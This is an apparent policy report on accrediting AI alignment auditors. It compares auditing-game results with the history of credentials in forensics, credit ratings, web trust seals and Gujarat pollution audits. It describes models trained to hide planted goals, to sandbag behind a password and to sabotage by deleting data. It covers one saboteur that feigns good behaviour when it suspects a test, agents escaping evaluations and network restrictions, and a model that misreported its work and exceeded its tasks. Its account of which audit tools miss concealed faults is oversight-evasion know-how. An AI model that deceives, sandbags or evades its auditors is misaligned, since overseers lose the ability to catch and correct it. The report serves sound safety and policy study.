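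The behaviours range from flattering the user to secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers made 56 models, planting each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and using two methods to train the models not to confess. They needed this extra training because many of the models confessed when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues report in a summary of the work that the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before the extra training, and on about 2% after the stricter of the two methods.

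The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any was right. Each set-up got 16 runs on every target model.

With chat alone, the agent found the planted behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tools used a helper model to write many varied prompts, try them on the target and pass the results to the agent. With each of three such tools, the agent succeeded between 52% and 58% of the time. One of these tools has the target write the user's side of a conversation. It worked well on a model that gave only praise to Anthropic's researchers and treated everybody else normally. The model repeatedly wrote messages from users who worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to identify the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how it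 had been planted.

Tools for examining a model's internals did worse. They helped somewhat with the easiest models, but made the agent slightly less successful on models with the stricter training against confession. Sparse autoencoders added little overall. One tool, which pushes a model's internal signals towards honesty, cut the success rate to 22.3% because the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time on them.

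How the models were trained affected the agent's success as much as the tool it used. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded with 51.3% of the easiest group of models and 22.2% of the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse.

The most awkward result for accreditation concerns Petri, the open-source tool for long automated conversations of the sort Anthropic uses in its audits. An agent that could read Petri's transcripts succeeded 30.9% of the time, less often than the agent that only chatted. However, the researchers used Petri's first version with its standard scenarios, which mostly offer the model a chance at high-stakes sabotage and weren't written to catch flattery or a fondness for animals. Petri did help with some behaviours, such as deferring to mistaken users, where it raised detection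 from 17 of 64 runs to 41. But agents with Petri's transcripts relied on them too much and explored less, and they recognised the animal-welfare model in only 37 of 64 runs, against 60 without Petri.

A better auditor would probably raise all these figures, since Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often had the evidence and failed to use it. In one case the planted behaviour was cheating on programming tests, and a tool's output pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A stronger model might have made the connection, though a stronger target might also hide its behaviour better.

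AuditBench can't measure specificity, because every one of its models has something planted in it.

### Models that hide what they can do

The UK AI Security Institute tested both scores in a game described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, and another team had to work out which were sandbagging. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign, but the first team had given them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

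In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and measure signals inside the models. They classified one of the five models correctly, catching one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagging all three benign models as sandbaggers. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly. Random guessing would get two or three right on average.

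Reading the transcripts failed because the sandbaggers had learned to copy a weaker model's answers, so their mistakes looked like those of a model that knew less. Probes, which are simple detectors trained on a network's internal signals, did better. They correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger on many tests, but the double negatives also triggered them, and the auditors could not easily tell when to trust them.

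Training was the most effective approach. When the auditors trained a sandbagger on a single correct answer to a test question, it returned to full performance. But the same training sometimes improved benign models too, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues still advise developers to use this kind of training, because it removes the underperformance whether or not anyone can prove it was there.

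The paper cautions that the game had only one team of auditors and that the builders trained models directly to underperform, which may be harder to detect than sandbagging that arises by accident. The auditors had done much better in an easier trial game, although they still missed a sandbagger.

### A test of Anthropic's own audit

Anthropic has also tested a light version of the audit it runs before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two benign versions. Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts for each model. Sam Bowman, who plays a similar part in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

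Bowman classified all five models correctly, and put the chance that the saboteurs were working against the company at more than 97%. On its own, the automated auditor would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. Its scores for individual transcripts were almost always correct, but it lost the evidence when it averaged and summarized them, because all five models also misbehaved in other, more random ways. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the worst scores.

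This is the best result for any audit in these studies, but it was on the easiest kind of target, since nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. Treutlein and colleagues write that a model that only did slightly poor work that looked like honest error would be much harder to catch, and that they haven't seen their automated agents investigate such cases well.

### Which methods came out on top

| Study | What auditors looked for | What helped most | What helped little or misled |
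|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025) | An objective of pleasing the reward model | Interpretability tools; searching the training data | Single runs that fixated on a first guess |
| Taylor and colleagues (2025) | Deliberate underperformance | Training on one correct answer | Reading transcripts; changing the prompt |
| Treutlein and colleagues (2026) | Open sabotage | A person reading the worst transcripts | Average scores; automatic summaries |
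| Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) | Fourteen behaviours that models deny | Large numbers of varied prompts | Sparse autoencoders; steering towards honesty |

The ranking of auditing tools changed from study to study. An accreditor writing a syllabus in the summer of 2025 would have had good reason to put sparse autoencoders near the top. Within a year, sparse autoencoders had added little in AuditBench, and Szablewski and colleagues had left them out of their main results because they gave so little valid signal. An accreditor who relied on AuditBench instead would have chosen prompting tools. One of these, having the model write the user's messages, didn't help when Taylor and colleagues tried it on their sandbagging models.

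People who want to wait can fairly cite this, but it doesn't quite show that methods go out of date. The studies used different targets, different auditors and different versions of each tool, so the changes may mean only that the best method depends on the model. Sparse autoencoders still helped in some AuditBench cases, raising the success rate on one model that was sceptical of AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. Under either explanation, a rule requiring several different kinds of method would have worked better than one naming a single preferred method, which would have been wrong for many of these models.

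Researchers are also still developing new tools. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a method that turns a network's internal signals into ordinary sentences. To check that little has been lost, Anthropic has a second model try to rebuild the signals from those sentences. Anthropic tested the method in an auditing game it had used before. Agents with the tool found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without it, according to a summary by the website Noqta. That is a large improvement, but agents with the tool would still miss the motive in most runs.

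An auditing tool can get worse at some tasks with further training. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether these autoencoders could reveal, among other things, that a model had made something up without saying so. Every score improved early in the autoencoder's training, but some of the auditing scores fell with longer training. An accreditor that approved natural language autoencoders as a category would therefore approve both good and bad versions.

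### Planted problems and natural ones

All these success rates come from deliberately planted faults. Faults that arise from ordinary training could be easier or harder to find.

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method of planting a habit in a model affects how well auditing tools find it. They gave small models one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines when discussing the military. They planted each habit in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the different versions showed it about equally often. The same tool could still do well on one version and badly on another. The habit was often harder to find when the researchers worked it into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a real fault would arise, than when they added it at the end. Results from auditing games may therefore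 be too optimistic. However, the models had only about a billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models.

Crude planting can also make a fault harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to train your model organism* that narrow training often damages a model. One set of released models had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", so an auditor could not get them to give a reason. They retrained 80 such models more gently. Where general ability recovered most, a tool that reads a model's partly formed predictions of the next word also became better at identifying the hidden rule. Detection rates measured on crudely planted faults could therefore be too high or too low, and nobody can yet correct for the error.

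Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviour that no one had planted. They ran models on real users' prompts, had an agent pick out strange behaviour, and then edited the prompt to find the cause. The model Gemma, for example, misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. After the agent changed two names in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in 1 of 30.

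They used thousands of these cases to test three kinds of tool that read a model's internals, all of which had helped auditors find planted faults. Another agent saw a conversation and had to predict whether a particular edit would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies, even after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night trying to improve the set-up. The tools' output usually included both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never connected them.

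The task was different from looking for a hidden goal, and the predictor could already read the whole conversation. The result still weakens the case for approving a tool because it does well on planted faults. The editing method looks promising. It costs one or two dollars per case, and it traced one model's willingness to help an employee get round a safety review to a line in the system prompt telling the model to be "direct, honest, and bold". But it works only on behaviour that appears in the sampled answers, so it won't expose a goal that a model never acts on during the audit.

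### When a model suspects a test

Auditors used to measure evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, by counting how often the model mentioned it, but this misses many cases. Anthropic's language autoencoders picked up signs of awareness in test conversations even when the model almost never mentioned it. Noqta reports that in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these signs appeared in about 16% of tests involving destructive code and 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations.

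The tool's sentences aren't a transcript of the model's thoughts. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, notes that the tool's early training data came from asking another Claude model to imagine what a model's thoughts would sound like, so some of the style comes from those imagined thoughts. The gap between tests and real use is harder to dismiss, because the same tool produced both figures.

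A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always act differently, but one of Treutlein's saboteurs shows how it could. An employee pressed the model to release another AI system without permission. In its private reasoning, the model considered that this would hurt Anthropic, which it wanted to do, but also that the request might be a test and that refusing could earn it more freedom for sabotage later. It refused, and an auditor who saw only the reply would have marked it as good behaviour.

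Treutlein and colleagues leave to future work the study of saboteurs that reliably recognise tests. Claude models have since become more likely to say they suspect a test, so success rates from earlier auditing games may overstate how well the same audit would do on a new model.

### Two auditors, one model

There is little direct evidence on how often different auditors agree about a frontier model. When Anthropic and OpenAI examined each other's models in 2025, each used its own tests. Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's results had taught it about limitations in its own models, which is a reason to use a second auditor. But because the tests differed, the exercise can't show how often two auditors looking for the same thing would agree.

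The auditing games give a rough idea of how often auditors would disagree. An agent found the fault in the model that was sceptical of regulation in 8 of 16 runs. At that rate, two identical auditors working separately would disagree about half the time, without either being careless. In Treutlein's game, Bowman and the automated auditor had the same transcripts and came to different conclusions about two of the three saboteurs.

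This makes it hard to inspect auditors by re-performing their audits. If a second auditor finds a fault that the first missed, the inspector can't tell from that alone whether the first was negligent or unlucky. The pooled agents' results in Anthropic's 2025 study suggest that disagreement is more useful when several auditors work separately and then follow up everything that any of them finds.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

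The Hugging Face hack and Anthropic's three break-ins, which came to light in July 2026, gave auditors known cases of misbehavior that nobody had planted, against which they could check their methods. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* recounts that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and were still trying to complete their assignment.

Anthropic's evaluations didn't catch the break-ins, and its earlier tests had missed the login-screen hacks. The tests were evidently poor at detecting models that get around access controls to finish a job.

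It is harder to say whether earlier assessments of OpenAI's models gave fair warning, because the best public measurement came after the incidents. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Testers can therefore measure this kind of behaviour when they look for it.

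Assessments would be easier to check against events if they included predictions. Treutlein and colleagues explain that the scores from Anthropic's automated audit can only be used to compare models, because their absolute level depends on an arbitrary mix of deliberately provocative prompts. A score that puts a new model slightly ahead of the last one can't turn out to be wrong the way a stated 2% chance of a break-in could.

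An audit that finishes just before release can also come too late to prevent harm like the break-ins, which happened during testing. In a later case, on 20 September, an agent in training at OpenAI got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company has been reviewing what its newer models did in testing and has said it may find more incidents, so the record of incidents for checking audits against is still incomplete.

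### The release that OpenAI called off

Alignment tests did change one important decision that autumn. On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, and according to Mint it used outside tools when that was unsafe.

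The model had also become less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, or giving up before a task is finished. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between pushing through obstacles and staying within limits, and said that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying in scope and reporting its work.

OpenAI gave up a planned launch over these results, which is good evidence that it took them seriously. But the company also faced other pressure. It was already under scrutiny for the Hugging Face attack, and days earlier it had paused training and other work with its most capable models. Nobody can know whether Astra would have caused harm.

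OpenAI's staff checked whether the model had stayed within its permissions and accurately reported what it had done, so the decision also didn't depend on finding a hidden goal. Treutlein's game suggests that auditors are already fairly good at catching open misbehaviour. They do much worse with models trained to conceal the problem, and a clean audit of such a model is still weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

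## What early credentials did in other fields

People who want to wait predict that accrediting auditors early would entrench weak methods and falsely reassure the public. We can check both predictions against the history of other fields, because governments, courts and companies have often given experts official standing before anyone had shown how well their methods worked.

A credential is only one influence on how experts behave, though. They may also go easy on whoever pays them, the law may require people to rely on their results, and their methods may be bad. The table shows how these conditions differed in five fields. A trust seal is a badge that a website displays to reassure visitors. Gujarat is an Indian state that requires heavily polluting factories to hire auditors.

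| Field | Who held the credential | Who paid | Legal weight of the result | Quality of the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair and bite-mark comparison, US | Some laboratories and examiners | Mostly police and prosecutors | Evidence in criminal trials | Poor or unmeasured |
| DNA profiling, US | Laboratories | Mostly the state | Evidence in criminal trials | Unreliable at first, later excellent for simple samples |
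| Credit ratings, US | Rating agencies | The seller of the bond | Part of many financial rules | Fair for company bonds, poor for mortgage securities |
| Website trust seals | Websites | The website | Very little | Weak checks |
| Pollution audits, Gujarat | Audit firms | The factory | Grounds for fines or closure | Good |

### Hair and bite marks

For decades, examiners in American crime labs compared hairs under a microscope and told juries whether a hair from the crime scene could have come from the defendant. Dentists gave similar evidence about bite marks, and a professional board has certified some of them since the 1970s. Hardly anyone had measured how often either group was wrong.

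In 2009 the US National Research Council published a study of forensic science that Congress had ordered. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, the study concluded that no method except DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to reliably connect evidence to a particular person.

The Council wanted more credentials as well as more research. *'Badly Fragmented' Forensic Science System Needs Overhaul* (2009), the National Academies' news release for the study, lists the lack of rigorous, mandatory certification among the field's problems, along with the shortage of published research on whether the methods work. The study itself, *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, outlines what mandatory laboratory accreditation might include, such as site visits by outside evaluators, an appeals process and repeated inspections. A laboratory could meet all these requirements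 and still rely on a test that didn't work, unless the accreditation standards also required proof that it did.

*Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) later spelled out what that proof would be. The report came from PCAST, a council of scientists and engineers that advised President Obama. It says a method has "foundational validity" if studies have shown that the same examiner gets the same result twice, that different examiners agree, and that the measured error rate is low enough for the method's intended use. More than one research group has to do the testing, under conditions that resemble real work.

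When a method depends on an examiner's judgement, as hair comparison does, researchers can't check it step by step. PCAST recommends giving many examiners many samples whose source the researchers know and counting the mistakes, which it calls a black-box study.

PCAST considers the individual expert's reliability separately. Examiners must show in tests that they can apply the method, and must not claim more accuracy than the studies support. If a method wrongly declares a match 1 time in 50, an examiner can't tell a jury that mistakes are practically impossible. PCAST adds that experience, certification, accreditation and codes of ethics can't replace evidence that a method is valid.

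Bite-mark analysis failed this standard badly. In the few studies available, the false-match rate was typically above 10% and sometimes far higher. Examiners couldn't even agree on whether an injury was a human bite. PCAST thought the method had so little promise that it advised against spending much on improving it.

Hair comparison was better than guessing, but much less reliable than juries believed. In 2002 the FBI used DNA tests to recheck hairs that its examiners had matched under the microscope, and found that 11% of the matched pairs came from different people. This figure also depends on how often the police had sent in hair from the right suspect, so it doesn't give the method's specificity.

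The examiners' testimony was worse than their matching. In 2012 the Justice Department and the FBI began to review more than 3,000 old cases with the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). NACDL's *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project* gives the results up to March 2015. The reviewers had found 268 trials in which an examiner's testimony counted against the defendant, and in 257 of them, or 96%, the testimony included erroneous statements. At least 35 of the 268 trials ended in a death sentence, and 33 of those 35 involved errors. According to the joint announcement, NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015), 26 of 28 FBI analysts had made such errors in testimony or in reports.

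Wisconsin Watch's *Hair analysis here's how the FBI got it wrong* (2017) explains that examiners were counted as in error if they claimed or implied that a hair could have come from only one person, or if they attached a statistical probability to the match. So the 96% is the share of trials in which an examiner claimed more than the science supported, and many of the matches may have been correct.

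This is a severe case of false assurance, and it harmed defendants, but accreditation didn't cause most of it. The FBI's laboratory wasn't accredited until 1998. The review covered cases from before 2000, when the laboratory began routinely testing the DNA in hairs (NACDL, 2015). Juries trusted the examiners because they worked for the FBI and a judge had let them testify. The examiners also had no client to please as a private auditor does, although they worked on the same side as the prosecution. The main causes were that nobody knew the method's error rate and that examiners habitually overstated what the method could show. A strict rule about testimony, like the one people in the middle position want for audit reports, could have prevented much of the overstatement without any advance in hair analysis.

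Forensic science fits the entrenchment prediction better, though courts probably did more than credentials to keep weak methods in use. Once one judge has admitted a method, later judges can cite that decision instead of examining the science. People who rely on a method also defend it. Two months after PCAST's report, the National District Attorneys Association (2016), which represented 2,500 district attorneys, wrote to Obama objecting to the report's logic. A decade after the 2009 study, journalists at The Intercept found that forensic science had made little progress.

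Bullet-lead analysis, which compared the chemical composition of bullets, ended much faster. The FBI commissioned a review from the National Research Council, which reported in 2004 that the evidence was too weak to link one bullet to another. The FBI dropped the test the following year. Its laboratory could do so without waiting for judges to overturn earlier rulings.

Alignment audits resemble hair comparison in that both rely on an examiner's judgment. In an audit, a person or an AI judge reads transcripts and decides what they show. The auditing games are small black-box studies, but few groups have run them, and mostly on models unlike the newest ones. A good study of hair comparison would remain useful for a long time because human hair doesn't change, whereas a study of alignment auditing may not apply to a model released six months later.

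A more worrying difference is that DNA testing exposed the forensic errors, and alignment auditors have no second method like it. By 2016, DNA tests had helped to exonerate 342 convicted people, many of whom had faced faulty forensic testimony. The tests gave investigators a separate and far more accurate way to learn who had left a hair behind. Without such a check, a weak alignment test could stay in use longer before anyone proved it weak.

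### How DNA profiling changed its main technique

DNA profiling also began badly. People hailed it as infallible when it reached the courts in the late 1980s, but PCAST reports that laboratories had no validated, consistent procedure for defining a person's DNA pattern, deciding when two patterns matched, or calculating how often a match would arise by chance. In 1989 a New York court ruled DNA evidence inadmissible. Scientists inside and outside forensics then worked together on methods that courts could trust.

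A working group organised by the FBI issued its first quality guidelines the same year. At the time, laboratories cut DNA into fragments and compared their lengths, which took weeks and needed a fairly large sample. During the 1990s they replaced this technique with one that copies short, repeated stretches of DNA and works on a tiny stain. The early standards therefore didn't entrench the first technique.

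One reason is that the standards dealt largely with how a laboratory should prove that a technique worked. Laboratories had to validate a new procedure before using it on real cases, so they could adopt a better technique once they had validated it. The FBI's present standards also require examiners to run control samples that reveal contamination, and every analyst who works on criminal cases must take a proficiency test twice a year. PCAST thinks these tests need improvement. Laboratories accept the rules because they must follow them to take part in the national DNA database.

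The new technique was also easy to test. A laboratory can take blood from volunteers, mix up the tubes and see whether its analysts sort them correctly. It can repeat this hundreds of times, so supporters of a better technique don't have to spend years arguing for it.

Outside geneticists also helped. They used the same techniques for their own research in hospitals and universities, and could criticise crime laboratories without risking their jobs. The New York ruling had made their criticism hard to ignore, because a laboratory that couldn't answer it might lose its cases.

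The credential in this case supported a good method, but most of the improvement came from the science and the court's refusal. Commercial pressure was also weak, because public laboratories did most of the work.

Some early choices in DNA profiling did become entrenched. Two profiles are comparable only if laboratories have examined the same places on the DNA. The FBI chose 13 places for its database in 1997, and when it expanded the set in 2017, it kept all 13 and added seven. Replacing the original 13 would have made millions of stored profiles useless. Alignment auditors who have years of scores from one set of automated conversations will have a similar reason to keep using it. They could likewise add new tests while keeping enough of the old ones for comparison.

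The reputation of DNA evidence also led people to trust it in uses where it hadn't been shown to be reliable. Analysing blood from one person requires little judgement. A smear on a door handle may contain DNA from several people in unknown proportions, and although the laboratory work is the same, the interpretation is much harder. In some mixtures, the chance that an innocent person would seem to fit is millions of times higher than with a simple sample. Examiners used to decide largely by judgement whether a suspect's DNA was in a mixture, and PCAST found that this subjective analysis was not valid. Computer programs did better, but by 2016 studies had established their validity only in limited cases, such as a mixture of three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA.

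A jury that heard "DNA match" from a well-run laboratory had little chance of noticing whether the sample contained one person's DNA or a harder-to-interpret mixture from several people. An auditor accredited to assess a single chatbot could likewise gain unearned credibility when auditing hundreds of agents.

Alignment auditing mostly lacks the conditions that helped DNA profiling. Planting an objective in a frontier model costs far more than drawing blood from a volunteer, and the result may not resemble a goal that arose by accident. University researchers could run DNA tests in their own laboratories, but they need a developer's permission to study the internals of a closed model. An accreditor could copy the rule that laboratories must validate new techniques, but would find it much harder to supply the known answers that made the rule work.

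### Credit ratings and the law

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay. American bank regulators had used ratings since the 1930s, but in 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees financial markets, wanted to let brokers hold less capital against bonds with good ratings. It had to decide whose ratings counted, so it created an official list of agencies, which named Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch.

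Regulators then used the same list of recognised rating agencies in other rules, for example to decide which bonds a money-market fund could hold. A company that wanted to sell bonds to investors covered by these rules needed a rating from a recognised agency, even if the investors thought the rating was of poor quality.

The SEC's main test for joining its list of recognized credit rating agencies was whether investors already widely accepted an agency's ratings. Newcomers found this test hard to pass because the rules gave investors a reason to use agencies already on the list. A few more agencies got in, but by the early 2000s mergers had brought the number back to three. Congress replaced the system with a more open one in 2006.

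By then the agencies were rating huge numbers of securities that banks had assembled from home loans. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the 2008 crash, found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Some of the downgraded securities eventually paid in full, but investors had bought them as the safest grade available.

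Payment was part of the problem with rating agencies, as Scholl argues in comparing them with AI verifiers. The bank selling a security chose and paid the agency that rated it, so the bank could switch to an agency that would give a better rating. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that support this. One compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, the first paid by the companies and the second by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

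The other study compared two teams inside a single agency. The team that monitored securities after their sale made more accurate judgements than the team that dealt with clients, and the size of the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. So the agency's official ratings didn't fully reflect what its monitoring team knew.

The methods were also weak. The agencies' models drew on decades in which American house prices had never fallen sharply nationwide. Their ratings of ordinary company bonds held up much better under the same recognition and payment system. For those ratings, they had about a century of company defaults to learn from. The SEC had recognised the agencies as a whole, and regulators relied on their ratings of a new kind of security without requiring anyone to show that the methods worked for it.

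Legal force made the damage worse because it kept up demand for credit ratings whatever their quality. The ratings' legal role was also hard to undo. Congress told federal agencies to take ratings out of their rules in 2010, 35 years after the SEC created its list, and the same three firms still dominate the business. How rating agencies earn money changed even less. In 2008, New York's attorney general got them to charge banks upfront for their work, but banks still chose which agency to hire.

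This case supports the fear of entrenchment more than any other, but California's scheme has far less legal force. An audit under SB 813 may help a developer in court, and no law requires anyone to buy only audited models. The danger would grow if insurers, government buyers and other states began to use California's list of IVOs for their own purposes, as financial regulators did with the SEC's list.

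In one respect, alignment auditors have a harder job than the rating agencies had. A reader commented under Scholl's essay that the agencies could at least read all the loan records, while an auditor can inspect only part of a model. The agencies also rated thousands of securities, so their errors became obvious within a few years. There are only a handful of frontier models, so errors in alignment audits could take much longer to show up.

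### Trust seals on websites

In the early 2000s, people who shopped online often could not tell whether a website was honest. Companies such as TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites that met their standards. These schemes show what a credential can do when no law requires it.

Benjamin Edelman, then at Harvard Business School, found in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* that sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained when he looked only at complex commercial sites. In his earlier summary, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, which covers more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy.

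Edelman measured trustworthiness using SiteAdvisor, a service whose software checked downloads for spyware and gave each site a fresh email address to see whether spam followed. He disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected his conclusion, replying that about 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful site first had to change its policies, its practices or the site itself. TRUSTe also made the fair point that it was certifying something different. Its standards covered whether a site told users what it did with their data and got their consent, and a site could meet them and still offer a bad download. But a shopper who saw the word "trust" on a badge was unlikely to make that distinction.

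The rejection rate is a weaker defence, because a certifier can reject many applicants without singling out the dishonest ones. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 sites applying for a seal are dishonest, and the certifier rejects 120 of the 1,000 for reasons unrelated to honesty. It will probably reject about seven of the dishonest sites, and about 6% of the sites with a seal will be dishonest, the same share as among the applicants.

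Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which the people most eager for a certificate deserve it least. A well-known shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a dubious site gains a lot and can easily get one if the checks are shallow.

The websites paid for their seals, so TRUSTe had a reason to keep them happy. The Better Business Bureau's rival scheme, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements, and Edelman found that its seal was a mildly good sign that a site was trustworthy. Voluntary certification can therefore be useful if it is strict enough. TRUSTe also didn't always do the yearly reviews its rules required. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accused it of skipping more than 1,000 between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. An accreditor that promises frequent retests of alignment auditors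 would need the money and staff to carry them out.

The comparison with AI is loose because TRUSTe's seal went to websites, while accreditation would go to auditors. TRUSTe was closer to an IVO, and the websites were closer to developers. Hundreds of thousands of websites were also obscure, whereas everyone in AI policy knows the frontier developers by name, so a weak developer can't rely on being unknown.

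Adverse selection could still affect auditors, since an unknown firm with shallow tests needs a voluntary credential more than METR does. If accreditation required only paperwork, accredited auditors could end up weaker than the field as a whole. A practical exam would make that much less likely.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The auditors in Gujarat measured smoke and wastewater with standard equipment that worked. They held a credential with many of the safeguards that reformers now propose for AI auditors. Each four-person team had to meet technical standards, including degrees in chemistry, biology and engineering, and the state regulator recertified it every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for inaccurate reports.

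But the factories chose and paid the auditors, and the system had become close to worthless. Auditors and factory owners said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator barely looked at the reports because it didn't believe them.

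Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year trial of 473 factories. About half stayed under the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

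The researchers also had the engineers recheck a sample of factories under the old system. The engineers found 56% of readings within the legal limit, while the auditors had reported about 85%. The auditors seem to have invented many numbers that were just good enough to avoid attention. For airborne particles, they put 73% of factories slightly below the limit, but the engineers found only 19% there and 59% above it.

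Random assignment, central payment and the other changes together cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The trial probably didn't just attract better auditors, because some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the factories where the new rules applied. Neither the credential nor the measuring method can explain the improvement, because every auditor already held the regulator's certificate and both groups used the same method.

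Honest reports also led factories to pollute less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest factories cleaned up. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because factories with small violations had little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was slightly above the limit. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300.

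The trial tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much random assignment or central payment would have done alone. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Rechecks may also have had an effect. Auditors whose work the engineers had recently rechecked reported more accurately at factories under the old system, though not under the new one. They may have realised only then that rechecks could happen at old-system factories too.

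Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. An auditor could keep the higher fee without doing extra work if nobody rechecked the results, and a reputation for leniency would still attract clients if auditors weren't assigned at random. Even with all the changes, auditors reported 39% of factories as slightly below the particle limit, while the engineers found only 14% in that range.

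In response to the results, the regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 but did not introduce them until January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped to fund the trial. By then, factories had been choosing their own auditors for 19 years. The payment system had become entrenched, even though the method was sound. It isn't clear that Gujarat adopted central payment. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, an announcement by a research centre that runs such trials, mentions random assignment and rechecks but no central fund.

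India issued national rules for environmental auditors in 2025. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that an official agency certifies auditors by experience or exam and monitors their performance, and that experts expect the scheme's integrity to depend on whether the auditors are independent. Factories can still hire an auditor to check their own compliance. The rules also provide for assigning auditors at random, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*.

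The Gujarat trial is good evidence for assigning auditors and paying them from a common pool, as the proposed federal clearinghouse would do for AI. It can't show that independence helps an auditor whose tests don't work. A second team in Gujarat could find the true reading within days using the same equipment, but a second alignment auditor using the same tests would probably miss the same hidden goal as the first. Rechecks would work better on models or transcripts with planted faults, because the inspector would know the right answer.

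Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of similar factories, while AI has a few auditors and a few developers. Duflo and colleagues think auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, but recent American experience suggests to them that this isn't enough without oversight. They suggest that assignments should last longer than a year when an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. That would suit frontier AI, where an outsider may need months to understand how a company trains its models. But a longer assignment would give the auditor more time to become friendly with the staff.

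## What evidence should come before which credential

Experience in other fields suggests that an accreditor should see proof that a method works before approving it. How much proof depends on what the credential implies about an auditor's results. A listing in a public register implies almost nothing about them. A law that protects a developer after a clean audit treats the result as a reason to believe the model is safe, so it requires much stronger evidence.

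### Five kinds of evidence

The easiest evidence to collect is how well an audit detects planted problems. Auditing games can measure both sensitivity and specificity if they include clean models as well as flawed ones.

The results are only as reliable as the test models. Wang and colleagues would check that each model shows the planted behaviour when, and only when, the trigger is present, that it keeps its general abilities, and that its answers and internal signals on ordinary prompts resemble those of the original model. By their count, none of eleven earlier projects had fully measured whether the altered models could still hold a normal conversation.

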